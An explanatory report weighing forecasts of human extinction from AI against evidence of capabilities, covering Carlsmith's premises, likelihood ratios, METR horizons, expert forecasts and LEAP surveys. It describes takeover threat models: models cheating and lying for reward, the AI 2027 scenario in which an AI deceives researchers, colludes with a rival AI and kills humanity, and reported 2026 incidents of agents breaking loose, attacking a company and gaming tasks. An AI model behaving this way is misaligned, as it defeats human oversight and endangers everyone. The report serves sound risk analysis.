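# Forecasts of human extinction from AI and the evidence of AI capabilities

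## What is claimed, and how evidence about capabilities bears on it

Forecasts of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) claim that AI systems will kill every human being, or may do so with some stated probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the strongest of these claims in a 2025 book whose title states its thesis, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviewed in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In May 2023, hundreds of experts had signed a more cautious open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, takes that letter as a sign of how far the concern had spread. Critics think the evidence is missing. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company and so have a stake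 in the answer, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares argue from parables. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

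Both sides accept that AI systems have become more capable. Much of their disagreement is about how far this should raise anyone's estimate of the probability of human extinction.

### Three outcomes and two spans of time

Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The term draws on definitions such as that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If AI systems permanently governed the world and eight billion people lived under them without a say, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

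In its surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, which at today's population means more than 800 million deaths. An engineered pandemic could kill that many and still leave a civilisation able to recover. The probability of a global catastrophe is therefore different from the probability of human extinction, though press accounts often treat them as the same number.

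Forecasts also cover different periods. A near-term forecast covers roughly the ten years after it is made, while other well-known forecasts run to 2070, to 2100 or beyond. A 5% risk by 2070, spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021, comes to about 1% per decade. An even spread is unrealistic, because the danger would begin only once dangerous systems existed, but the calculation shows how someone can take the long-run risk seriously and still think extinction in the next ten years very unlikely. In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A short timeline is not in itself a forecast of catastrophe, because catastrophe would require several further steps.

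### From capability to catastrophe in six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out those steps and put a probability on each. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and chose 2070 as his date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were right.

The systems he has in mind combine three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world well enough to represent how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans in this sense but models only the game.

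The worry about such systems rests on the observation that power helps with almost any objective. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues ends its developers did not intend, therefore has a reason to acquire power and to prevent people from taking it away, if it plans well enough. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

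| Premise | What must be true by 2070 | Probability, if the premises above hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
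| Damaging power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result, about 5%, is a probability of existential catastrophe through this one route, not of extinction. Carlsmith's disempowerment premise would hold even if people survived without power, so on his numbers extinction by this route can be at most as likely as disempowerment.

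His reasons for the individual figures indicate what evidence could change them. He leaves a 20% chance that the premise about incentives is false, because many tasks may not need a planning, strategically aware system; collections of specialised tools might be enough. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raises a related doubt. She suggests that an AI system might forecast demand and draw up strategies for a supermarket chain, as someone trying to make the chain profitable would, without any tendency to seize every opportunity to do so. Such a system would be highly capable but would not behave as the argument requires.

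Carlsmith thinks alignment could be difficult because machine learning selects systems by their measurable behaviour, and developers neither directly control nor understand the objectives that result. But he also thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, and that ordinary testing might expose many problems before deployment. He gives a 35% chance that the damage would stay below a trillion dollars, largely because smaller failures could serve as warning shots and prompt a response. He equates a trillion dollars of damage with about six Hurricane Katrinas, which he considers far short of the end of human control.

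Carlsmith himself asks readers to put very little weight on the product. When he put low and high values into the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. People also hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the total. A catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises were false, which makes the product a lower bound for the wider class of power-seeking catastrophes. Carlsmith checked his answer with a three-premise version and again got about 5%, though he admits that he had by then grown used to the longer one. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the reviewer objects that the report treats safety as the default and asks what must go wrong, when one could equally ask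 what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks the report's framing may bias readers towards low numbers.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report: his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

### If the systems become feasible

Suppose now that progress in AI removes all doubt about feasibility. Set that premise to 100% and leave the others alone:

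0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079

If it were certain that humanity can build machines better than the best humans at science, strategy and persuasion, Carlsmith's estimate would rise from 5% to about 8%. The increase is limited because Carlsmith had already put feasibility at 65%, and dividing the total by 0.65 raises it by only about half.

In a May 2023 essay, Carlsmith used this same calculation to criticize his own estimate. His 5% implied that, once such a machine existed, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out well. He expected to be much less confident than that, so he concluded that 5% had been too low. Much of his later increase therefore came from correcting the other premises. He also asked whether the evidence since 2021 could justify more than doubling his estimate, and acknowledged that he may simply have been wrong in 2021.

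A second reason why 8% may be too low is that the calculation holds the remaining premises fixed, when faster progress could make some of them more likely. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty allows for half a century of research, which he calls a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive within a few years, most of that research will not have happened. He also argues that correction is harder when abilities climb very rapidly, for example because AI systems increasingly automate AI development. The world then gets less experience of small-scale failures and less time to act on it, and there is more general upheaval. A developer, or a misaligned system, with a lead of a few months also has a larger absolute advantage over everyone else.

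An example gives the size of the effect. Raise alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 60% each, figures chosen for illustration and not Carlsmith's:

0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 0.178

That is about 18%, more than twice the 8%. It can be consistent with the original 5%, because Carlsmith's conditional figures average over early and late arrivals. If early arrival accounts for 15 of his 65 percentage points and carries an 18% risk, the other 50 points must carry a risk of about 5% to keep the total the same. Someone with those beliefs would have good reason to become much more worried if they learned that the systems will come early, but not if they learned only that the systems will come by 2070.

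How soon capable systems arrive is a separate question from how suddenly they arrive. They might arrive soon, after a gradual climb with many visible failures, or decades from now, in a leap of a few months. Much of Barnett and colleagues' optimism depends on progress being gradual. They see a wide range of intermediate systems between a powerless one and one that could defeat humanity, each of which gives developers problems to observe and fix. They cite the language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as a series that became far more controllable in this way. Carlsmith agrees that visible failures could lead to correction. High-profile nuclear accidents helped to cut back nuclear power in countries like the United States, and frightening AI failures might likewise bring recalls, laws or outright bans. He thinks such correction could be enough, but that it could also fail because cautious developers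 who spend money on safety may fall behind reckless ones. Fast progress is therefore a reason to revisit the later premises, but it doesn't settle how much to revise them.

### Compatible with a forecast, or support for it

An observation is compatible with a forecast if it could occur with the forecast true. That is a very low bar. To support the forecast, the observation must be more probable if the forecast is true than if a rival is. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

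likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the forecast is true) ÷ P(observation, if the rival is true)

The ratio multiplies the odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. If an observation is twice as probable under the forecast as under its rival, the ratio is 2 and the odds become 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. If the ratio is 1, the probability stays at 5%, however striking the observation. Raising the probability from 5% to 50% would take a ratio of 19.

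Suppose a new AI model breaks the record on a difficult mathematics test. Someone who expects extinction within ten years might have given this result a 95% probability, and someone who expects AI to become a powerful tool under human control might have given it 90%. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the result would raise a 5% probability that the extinction forecast is right to only 5.3%. The person who forecast extinction can truthfully say they expected the result, but it barely supports their forecast because the other person expected it too.

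Carlsmith's original estimates give about a 35% chance that the AI systems he considers won't exist by 2070, a 60% chance that they will exist without causing the catastrophe he describes, and a 5% chance that they will cause it. Strong evidence of progress rules out the first possibility but leaves the ratio between the other two at 60 to 5, which makes the chance of catastrophe about 8%. Such evidence therefore counts strongly against a critic who thinks AI will stall, but hardly at all against one who thinks AI will advance and remain under control. Deciding between this second critic and someone who forecasts extinction takes other evidence, such as what AI systems do when they can get away with misbehaving, or whether people can correct them.

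There is also a limit to how much an expected event should raise someone's probability of catastrophe. If she gave the event a probability of *q* beforehand, its happening can multiply her probability of catastrophe by at most 1/*q*, so an event she thought 80% likely can raise it by at most a quarter. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from Grace, in which a man is travelling down a river by boat. He thinks it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and 10% likely that any such waterfall is big enough to kill him, so he puts his risk of death at 8%. A mile on, there should be a sign if the river is safe. He sees no sign there, and his risk rises to 10%. He could have predicted that increase, and it is legitimate, but if he jumps to 50% he has either seen something else or never believed his first estimate. The example is a fair model of anyone who expected rapid progress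 in AI, has watched it arrive, and reports being far more alarmed than before.

Observations named in advance are less prone to this kind of slippage. For example, Sarma and colleagues say the assumptions behind longer timelines would need revision if AI systems completed software projects of several weeks on their own, or automated more than half of AI research. Both indicators bear mainly on when powerful systems will arrive, and neither would show whether those systems were misaligned. The likelihood ratios of many similar observations also can't simply be multiplied, because ten test records set by one model may amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

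### The absence of a catastrophe so far

No AI system has caused anything close to human extinction, but this is weak evidence against the forecasts, though doubters sometimes cite it. On Carlsmith's account, the danger comes from systems that plan strategically and exceed the best humans in areas that bring power. If no such system has yet operated in the world, there was almost certain to be no catastrophe so far whether or not the forecast is true, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Hadshar makes a similar point about milder evidence: AI systems may begin to seek power only at levels of ability, or of consistency in pursuing goals, that the systems of 2023 had not reached.

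Weak evidence is still evidence, however, and Barnett and colleagues have a fair complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares can fit any observation to their theory. They say the pair treat bad conduct by an AI system as confirmation, and good conduct as a product of training that reveals little about the system's real motives. Bad conduct cannot support a theory that good conduct could not have weakened. Carlsmith, who is himself worried, also objects to treating evidence this way. He recalls a 2018 conversation in which someone was willing to accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. If discovering that an AI system had deceived its developers would raise the probability of catastrophe, then a long, thorough search that found no deception must lower it, though perhaps only a little. The size of the reduction depends on how closely today's systems resemble the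 dangerous ones. Anyone who expects the dangerous systems within two or three years presumably expects a close resemblance, and should give the conduct of present systems more weight than someone who expects them in 2060.

### Two yardsticks of capability

The time horizon is one of two measures of progress that come up constantly in the dispute. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% and sometimes 80%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

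METR arrives at it in stages. People with the relevant expertise do a collection of tasks against the clock, so that each task has a length in human time. The model then attempts the same tasks, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Long tasks defeat it more often than short ones, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to that model's record. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve equals one half, so log *t* = a/b. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model succeeds more often on shorter tasks.

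A 50% horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish in minutes, and the figure does not imply that it could do any two-hour job an employer gave it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version of the measure, which uses over a hundred tasks, all from software. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. It added that the margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models as they approach the limits of the test.

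The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models come so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. Because the index draws on many tests, it can still rank models after any one test saturates. However, a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work.

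In Carlsmith's scheme, both measures bear only on part of the question of feasibility. A very high score on either could still leave open whether the model would pursue its own objectives outside the test, and what those objectives would be.

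## The case for extinction within years

Most people who think AI could kill everyone within a few years expect AI systems to soon do AI research themselves. They think this could lead to humanity losing control, with death on a vast scale as a likely or possible result. The strongest version of the argument has five steps.

1. AI systems take over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, thinks full automation of that work "slightly more likely than not in 2027", though it could come in 2028 or 2029, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training technique behind ChatGPT and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, reasons from mathematics. He told an audience in Toronto, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime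 soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), that the advances AI brought to mathematics in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

2. Superintelligence follows quickly. Better AI systems get more out of the same computers and data, and so produce still better systems. Kokotajlo expects present weaknesses, such as the amount of data that models need in order to learn, to "melt away relatively quickly". Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's November report on Anthropic that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation, if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that report. When Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed him,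 Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

3. Developers can neither set the goals of such systems nor verify them. In the first of his Toronto lectures, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes an escalating conflict between developers and the systems they build. Training rewards high scores, and the resulting models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

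4. The systems can overpower humanity. Christiano lists hacking, political persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons among their advantages. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the path he describes: a group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself out, billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and they then overthrow the US government. Cotra expects the systems that emerge from the feedback loop to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", as Mother Jones quoted her in November 2026.

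5. People die as a result. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if people could not keep their environment habitable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone would. On their account a superintelligence needs no hatred of people to kill them. It would have its own uses for the Earth's matter and energy, and it would have reason to remove the one species that might build a rival.

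Steps 1 and 2 supply the words "within years", and steps 3 to 5 supply the extinction. Even Christiano does not treat a takeover as certain once superintelligence exists. He told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If takeover requires superintelligence, his two figures imply:

0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.30

So his estimates imply a roughly 30% chance that a superintelligence built within the year would also take over that year. This is a rough lower estimate, because his 10% figure allows for some slowing down, unlike his one-in-three figure. He said the risk of takeover at full speed would be well above 10%.

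### Why training may not produce the intended goals

The fullest defence of step 3 is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe AI systems as "Grown, Not Crafted". Engineers set up a process that adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the system's outputs score well. They do not write the system's goals line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it is aiming at.

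They argue that training on hard problems produces something that behaves as though it wants things. A system that looks for a way round an obstacle solves more problems than one that gives up, so training strengthens persistence whatever the problem. But the system won't necessarily want what its developers intended. The book's main example is evolution. Natural selection selected human ancestors only for how well they passed on their genes, and a liking for sweetness helped when sweet foods were scarce and nourishing. People ended up liking sweetness but not wanting to spread their genes as widely as possible. Once they had chemistry, they made contraceptives and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no nourishment. What people liked matched what natural selection favoured only while they had few options.

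Suppose developers train a chatbot to please its users, and it comes to want some feature of its conversations that accompanied pleased users during training. While the chatbot is weak, it can get that feature only from real users. A superintelligence with the same preference could manufacture the feature directly and would no longer need the users. The argument for extinction also requires the claim that very few of the things such a system might want are best served by keeping people alive and free.

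Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot rely on testing a system and correcting it, because every test takes place while the system is too weak to overpower humanity. A fix that works then can fail once the system is strong enough, and nobody gets a second attempt. They compare the problem with launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repair when something breaks.

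The evolutionary example is good evidence that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another. It is weaker evidence that the mismatch will be lethal, or that developers will miss it. Unlike natural selection, developers choose the training material, watch the results and retrain. The argument therefore depends heavily on how a system able to overpower humans would differ from one too weak to do so, and nobody has yet observed a system with that ability.

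The book also leaves the date open. It predicts what will happen if someone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and Yudkowsky and Soares treat the timing as much harder to predict than the outcome. A reader who accepts the book's whole argument still needs steps 1 and 2 to conclude that extinction will happen within years.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026), written a year after the original book, points to the AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, attacked other companies in July, and coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain resources. Christiano also thinks the July attack on the company Hugging Face unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. But he says the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

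### The path in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It puts dates on the argument through a month-by-month story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. At the time, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to reach or exceed human level, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

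In the story, OpenBrain's research runs 50% faster in early 2026 with the help of a model called Agent-1. By January 2027 its successor, Agent-2, has tripled the pace, and in February Chinese spies steal it. In March, OpenBrain develops a technique that lets models do much of their reasoning in strings of numbers instead of readable text. It also builds Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By June, most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful.

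In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-4 is built in September 2027 and is better than any human at AI research. Its copies think about fifty times as fast as people, so they do about a year of work each week. Training has made it good at its tasks and at looking obedient, but it does not share the company's aims, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers find evidence that it has been deceiving them, and someone leaks the finding to the press. In October, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

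The story then has two endings. In one, the committee slows down, returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and eventually gets a superintelligence that obeys a small group of people. In the other, the committee doesn't slow down, because DeepCent is only months behind. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which becomes superintelligent within weeks and makes itself indispensable to the government. During 2028 both countries give their AI systems zones where they can build robots and factories. The American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal, and their joint successor poses as the guarantor of a peace treaty. In mid-2030 it finds the remaining humans in the way of its expansion. It releases biological weapons that spread silently through the major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

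In the scenario, everyone dies more than two years after superintelligence arrives, long after anyone could have resisted. The system kills people to use the space they occupy, because it places no value on them, and not because the takeover requires it. If its preferences had been slightly different, the same story could have left people alive but powerless. The scenario is useful for showing that the five steps can be connected without an obvious gap. It is weaker as a forecast, because each added detail makes the whole story less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing.

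After the scenario came out, Kokotajlo moved his own forecast later, but he has since moved it earlier again. Mother Jones quoted him as writing in November 2026, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

### What each of them forecasts

Patel opened his November interview by describing Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him: "I don’t think that we will probably all be dead in a couple years." He expects a loss of control, with misaligned systems "running the show", unless the companies slow down substantially. Several of the best-known warnings of 2026 are also about takeover.

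Others do speak of extinction. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

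Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, then published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. They included Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, notes that Palisade admits the sample is unrepresentative. Palisade approached people through its contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety staff are over-represented. It released 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor from outside the companies, gave his view to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*.

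| Who | Outcome | Period | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Misaligned AI in control | "A couple years" | Probable, unless companies slow down substantially | Patel |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk", without a figure | Christiano |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None stated | About 50%, if developers build as fast as they can | Christiano |
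| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% | Axios |
| Nanda | Extinction | None stated | At least 10% | SMARTmania |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | About 50% | SMARTmania |
| Krueger | Extinction | None stated | More likely than not, unless governments change course | Mattila |

Only Hubinger's entry gives a number for extinction within a stated near-term period. Christiano warns that figures like these are not based on a model or a set of past cases, and that any number is "an expression of someone’s subjective opinion".

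Getting an extinction forecast from a takeover forecast requires estimating how likely a takeover is to cause extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has guessed that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction within three centuries, and that about half the people alive at the time would die in expectation. Combined with Christiano's 10% chance of a takeover in the next year, that guess gives a 2.5% chance of a takeover in that year that leads to extinction, though the last deaths might come long afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance that a takeover leads to extinction close to 100%.

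Yudkowsky, Soares and Krueger expect extinction unless someone prevents it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on their argument about training, which they made before the 2026 incidents that illustrate it. People who give lower probabilities tend to cite the state of preparations instead. Hubinger says that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. In an interview recorded in June 2026, Irving told Tom Reed that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He thinks the companies' combination of methods could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. A probability of one half is a natural way to express that uncertainty, and a good result in alignment research should change Irving's estimate a lot. It should change Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate much less, because they expect methods that work on weak systems to fail on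 strong ones.

Christiano relies more on recent events. He says the last three to six months have brought roughly what one might expect to see "shortly before something really bad were to happen". But the warnings of November 2026 are not independent assessments of those months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents both the AI Futures Project's new timelines and Christiano's predictions as reactions to METR's report. Cotra's post is also about that report, and Kokotajlo commented on the post before she published it. Mother Jones reports that Cotra and Christiano are married. It also reports that even among people who worry about existential risk, most expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away, not a few months.

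Opinion in that wider group varies widely. In February 2026, before the incidents of the summer, 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in the field gave their probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and differences over timing accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

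### Acting before the evidence is in

None of these people claims to have decisive evidence, but they give reasons for not waiting for it. One follows from the argument about testing. If conclusive evidence that a system would try to win can come only from a system strong enough to succeed, the evidence would arrive at the same time as the catastrophe. Another reason is speed, as Christiano doubts that the companies' risk assessment, or governance in general, is mature enough to notice in time when things are "starting to go off the rails". He also thinks a late pause could fail because spies could steal the most capable system, or the techniques behind it, while its developers held back. He therefore wants developers to pause improvements to their algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets.

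Such a policy does not require a high probability of extinction. Suppose the risk is 1% and a precaution removes a tenth of it. With eight billion people alive, the expected saving is:

0.01 × 0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 lives

*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate the difference between cautious predictions and cautious advice. Early on, many people, including epidemiologists, said that evidence for masks was lacking, and did not suggest wearing one anyway. They were cautious about predicting that masks would work, but the cautious advice would have been to wear one, since a mask costs little and might have helped. Similarly, a person can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still favour precautions.

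The argument works only if the precaution would reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost, and a long pause in AI development costs far more than a mask. More importantly, it is a reason to act at a given probability, not a reason to raise that probability. A forecast is also hard to test when the people who hold it expect no decisive evidence before the event, and the conditions attached to these forecasts make testing harder. If companies slow down and no disaster follows, Kokotajlo can say the slowdown worked, while his critics can say there was never any danger.

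Parts of the case can still be tested. Patel reports two forecasts of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and Ege Erdil, one of the three critics who called such stories unfalsifiable, puts it at around 20%. The likelihood ratio would favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 if the explosion happens by then, and Erdil by at least 1.6 if it doesn't. Either result would be evidence mainly about steps 1 and 2.

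Failures smaller than a catastrophe can provide evidence about step 3. The incidents of 2026 already do, though people interpret them differently. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts took them as grounds for tighter oversight, not panic. Developers could also test Christiano's view. He expects better grading of models' work and fixes for their cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but does not count on them after that. If these methods kept working as models overtook people in one field after another, his estimate of the danger should fall.

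## What forecasting panels and researcher surveys say

Forecasting panels and surveys of AI researchers mostly suggest that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, but probably won't, and very probably won't within a few years. The results are usually reported as medians, which differ between groups by a factor of ten or more because the respondents differ and the questions cover different outcomes and periods.

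### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists, so many of them do not build AI models.

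The ninth wave of questions ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Forecasters gave the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They answered for two possible worlds. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

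| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes the difference between the two worlds as roughly fivefold, which holds for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold, but the lower of the two probabilities is about 1 in 1,250.

The 2030 column covers less than five years, and even in the rapid-progress scenario the most powerful systems might exist for only the last part of that period. In this report, "near-term" means up to about 2036. If the risk between 2030 and 2050 is spread evenly, the median expert's figure for 2036 would be about 2.2% with rapid progress and 0.4% with slow progress. Someone who thinks the danger peaks soon after the most powerful systems arrive would put more of the risk before 2036.

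Extinction is a narrower outcome than global catastrophe, so the same experts must give it a lower probability than the table shows. An AI takeover that left almost everyone alive would not count as a global catastrophe in LEAP's sense, so Kokotajlo's forecast of misaligned systems "running the show" could come true without one. Hubinger's forecast conflicts with the panel more directly. He puts the probability of extinction within ten years above 10%, several times what the median expert gives the broader outcome over a similar period, even if AI progress is rapid.

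Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The panel does expect smaller disasters. The median expert put a 62% probability on AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. Multiplying these chances by the experts' 62% gives an overall probability of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be either errors that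 AI introduces into critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

At today's population, the death toll for a global catastrophe is about 16 million times the 50 deaths that would count as a harm event. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect a serious AI accident and still think mass death very unlikely, especially if they expect the accident to bring a strong response. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute did not count this as a restriction on release, because the models had already been released. The suspension is some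 evidence that a government can act quickly, but weak evidence that one would act before a disaster, or that its action would work against a system that conceals what it is doing.

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The median forecasts if progress is rapid were a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Forecasters who attributed a large share of the risk to AI thought it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, including war and disease, while those who gave it a smaller share considered the other dangers substantial on their own.

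### How much the pace of progress changes the forecast

LEAP's two sets of figures can be combined into one forecast by weighting each world by its probability. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress, and progress is otherwise slow, the risk by 2030 is:

*p* × 1% + (1 − *p*) × 0.08%

With *p* at 25%, that is 0.25% + 0.06%, or 0.31%. The same calculation for other values of *p*, and for the later dates, gives:

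| Probability of rapid progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 25% | 0.31% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.54% | 3% | 6% |
| 75% | 0.77% | 4% | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose a forecaster began 2026 with a 25% probability of rapid progress and the year's events made her certain of it. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 would more than triple but rise by less than one percentage point, while her estimate for 2100 would rise from 4% to 10%. As long as she keeps the median expert's view of what rapid progress would lead to, evidence about the pace of progress cannot raise her 2030 estimate above 1%. To get near Christiano's 10% chance of a takeover within a year, she would need other evidence, such as evidence on whether developers can control the systems they build.

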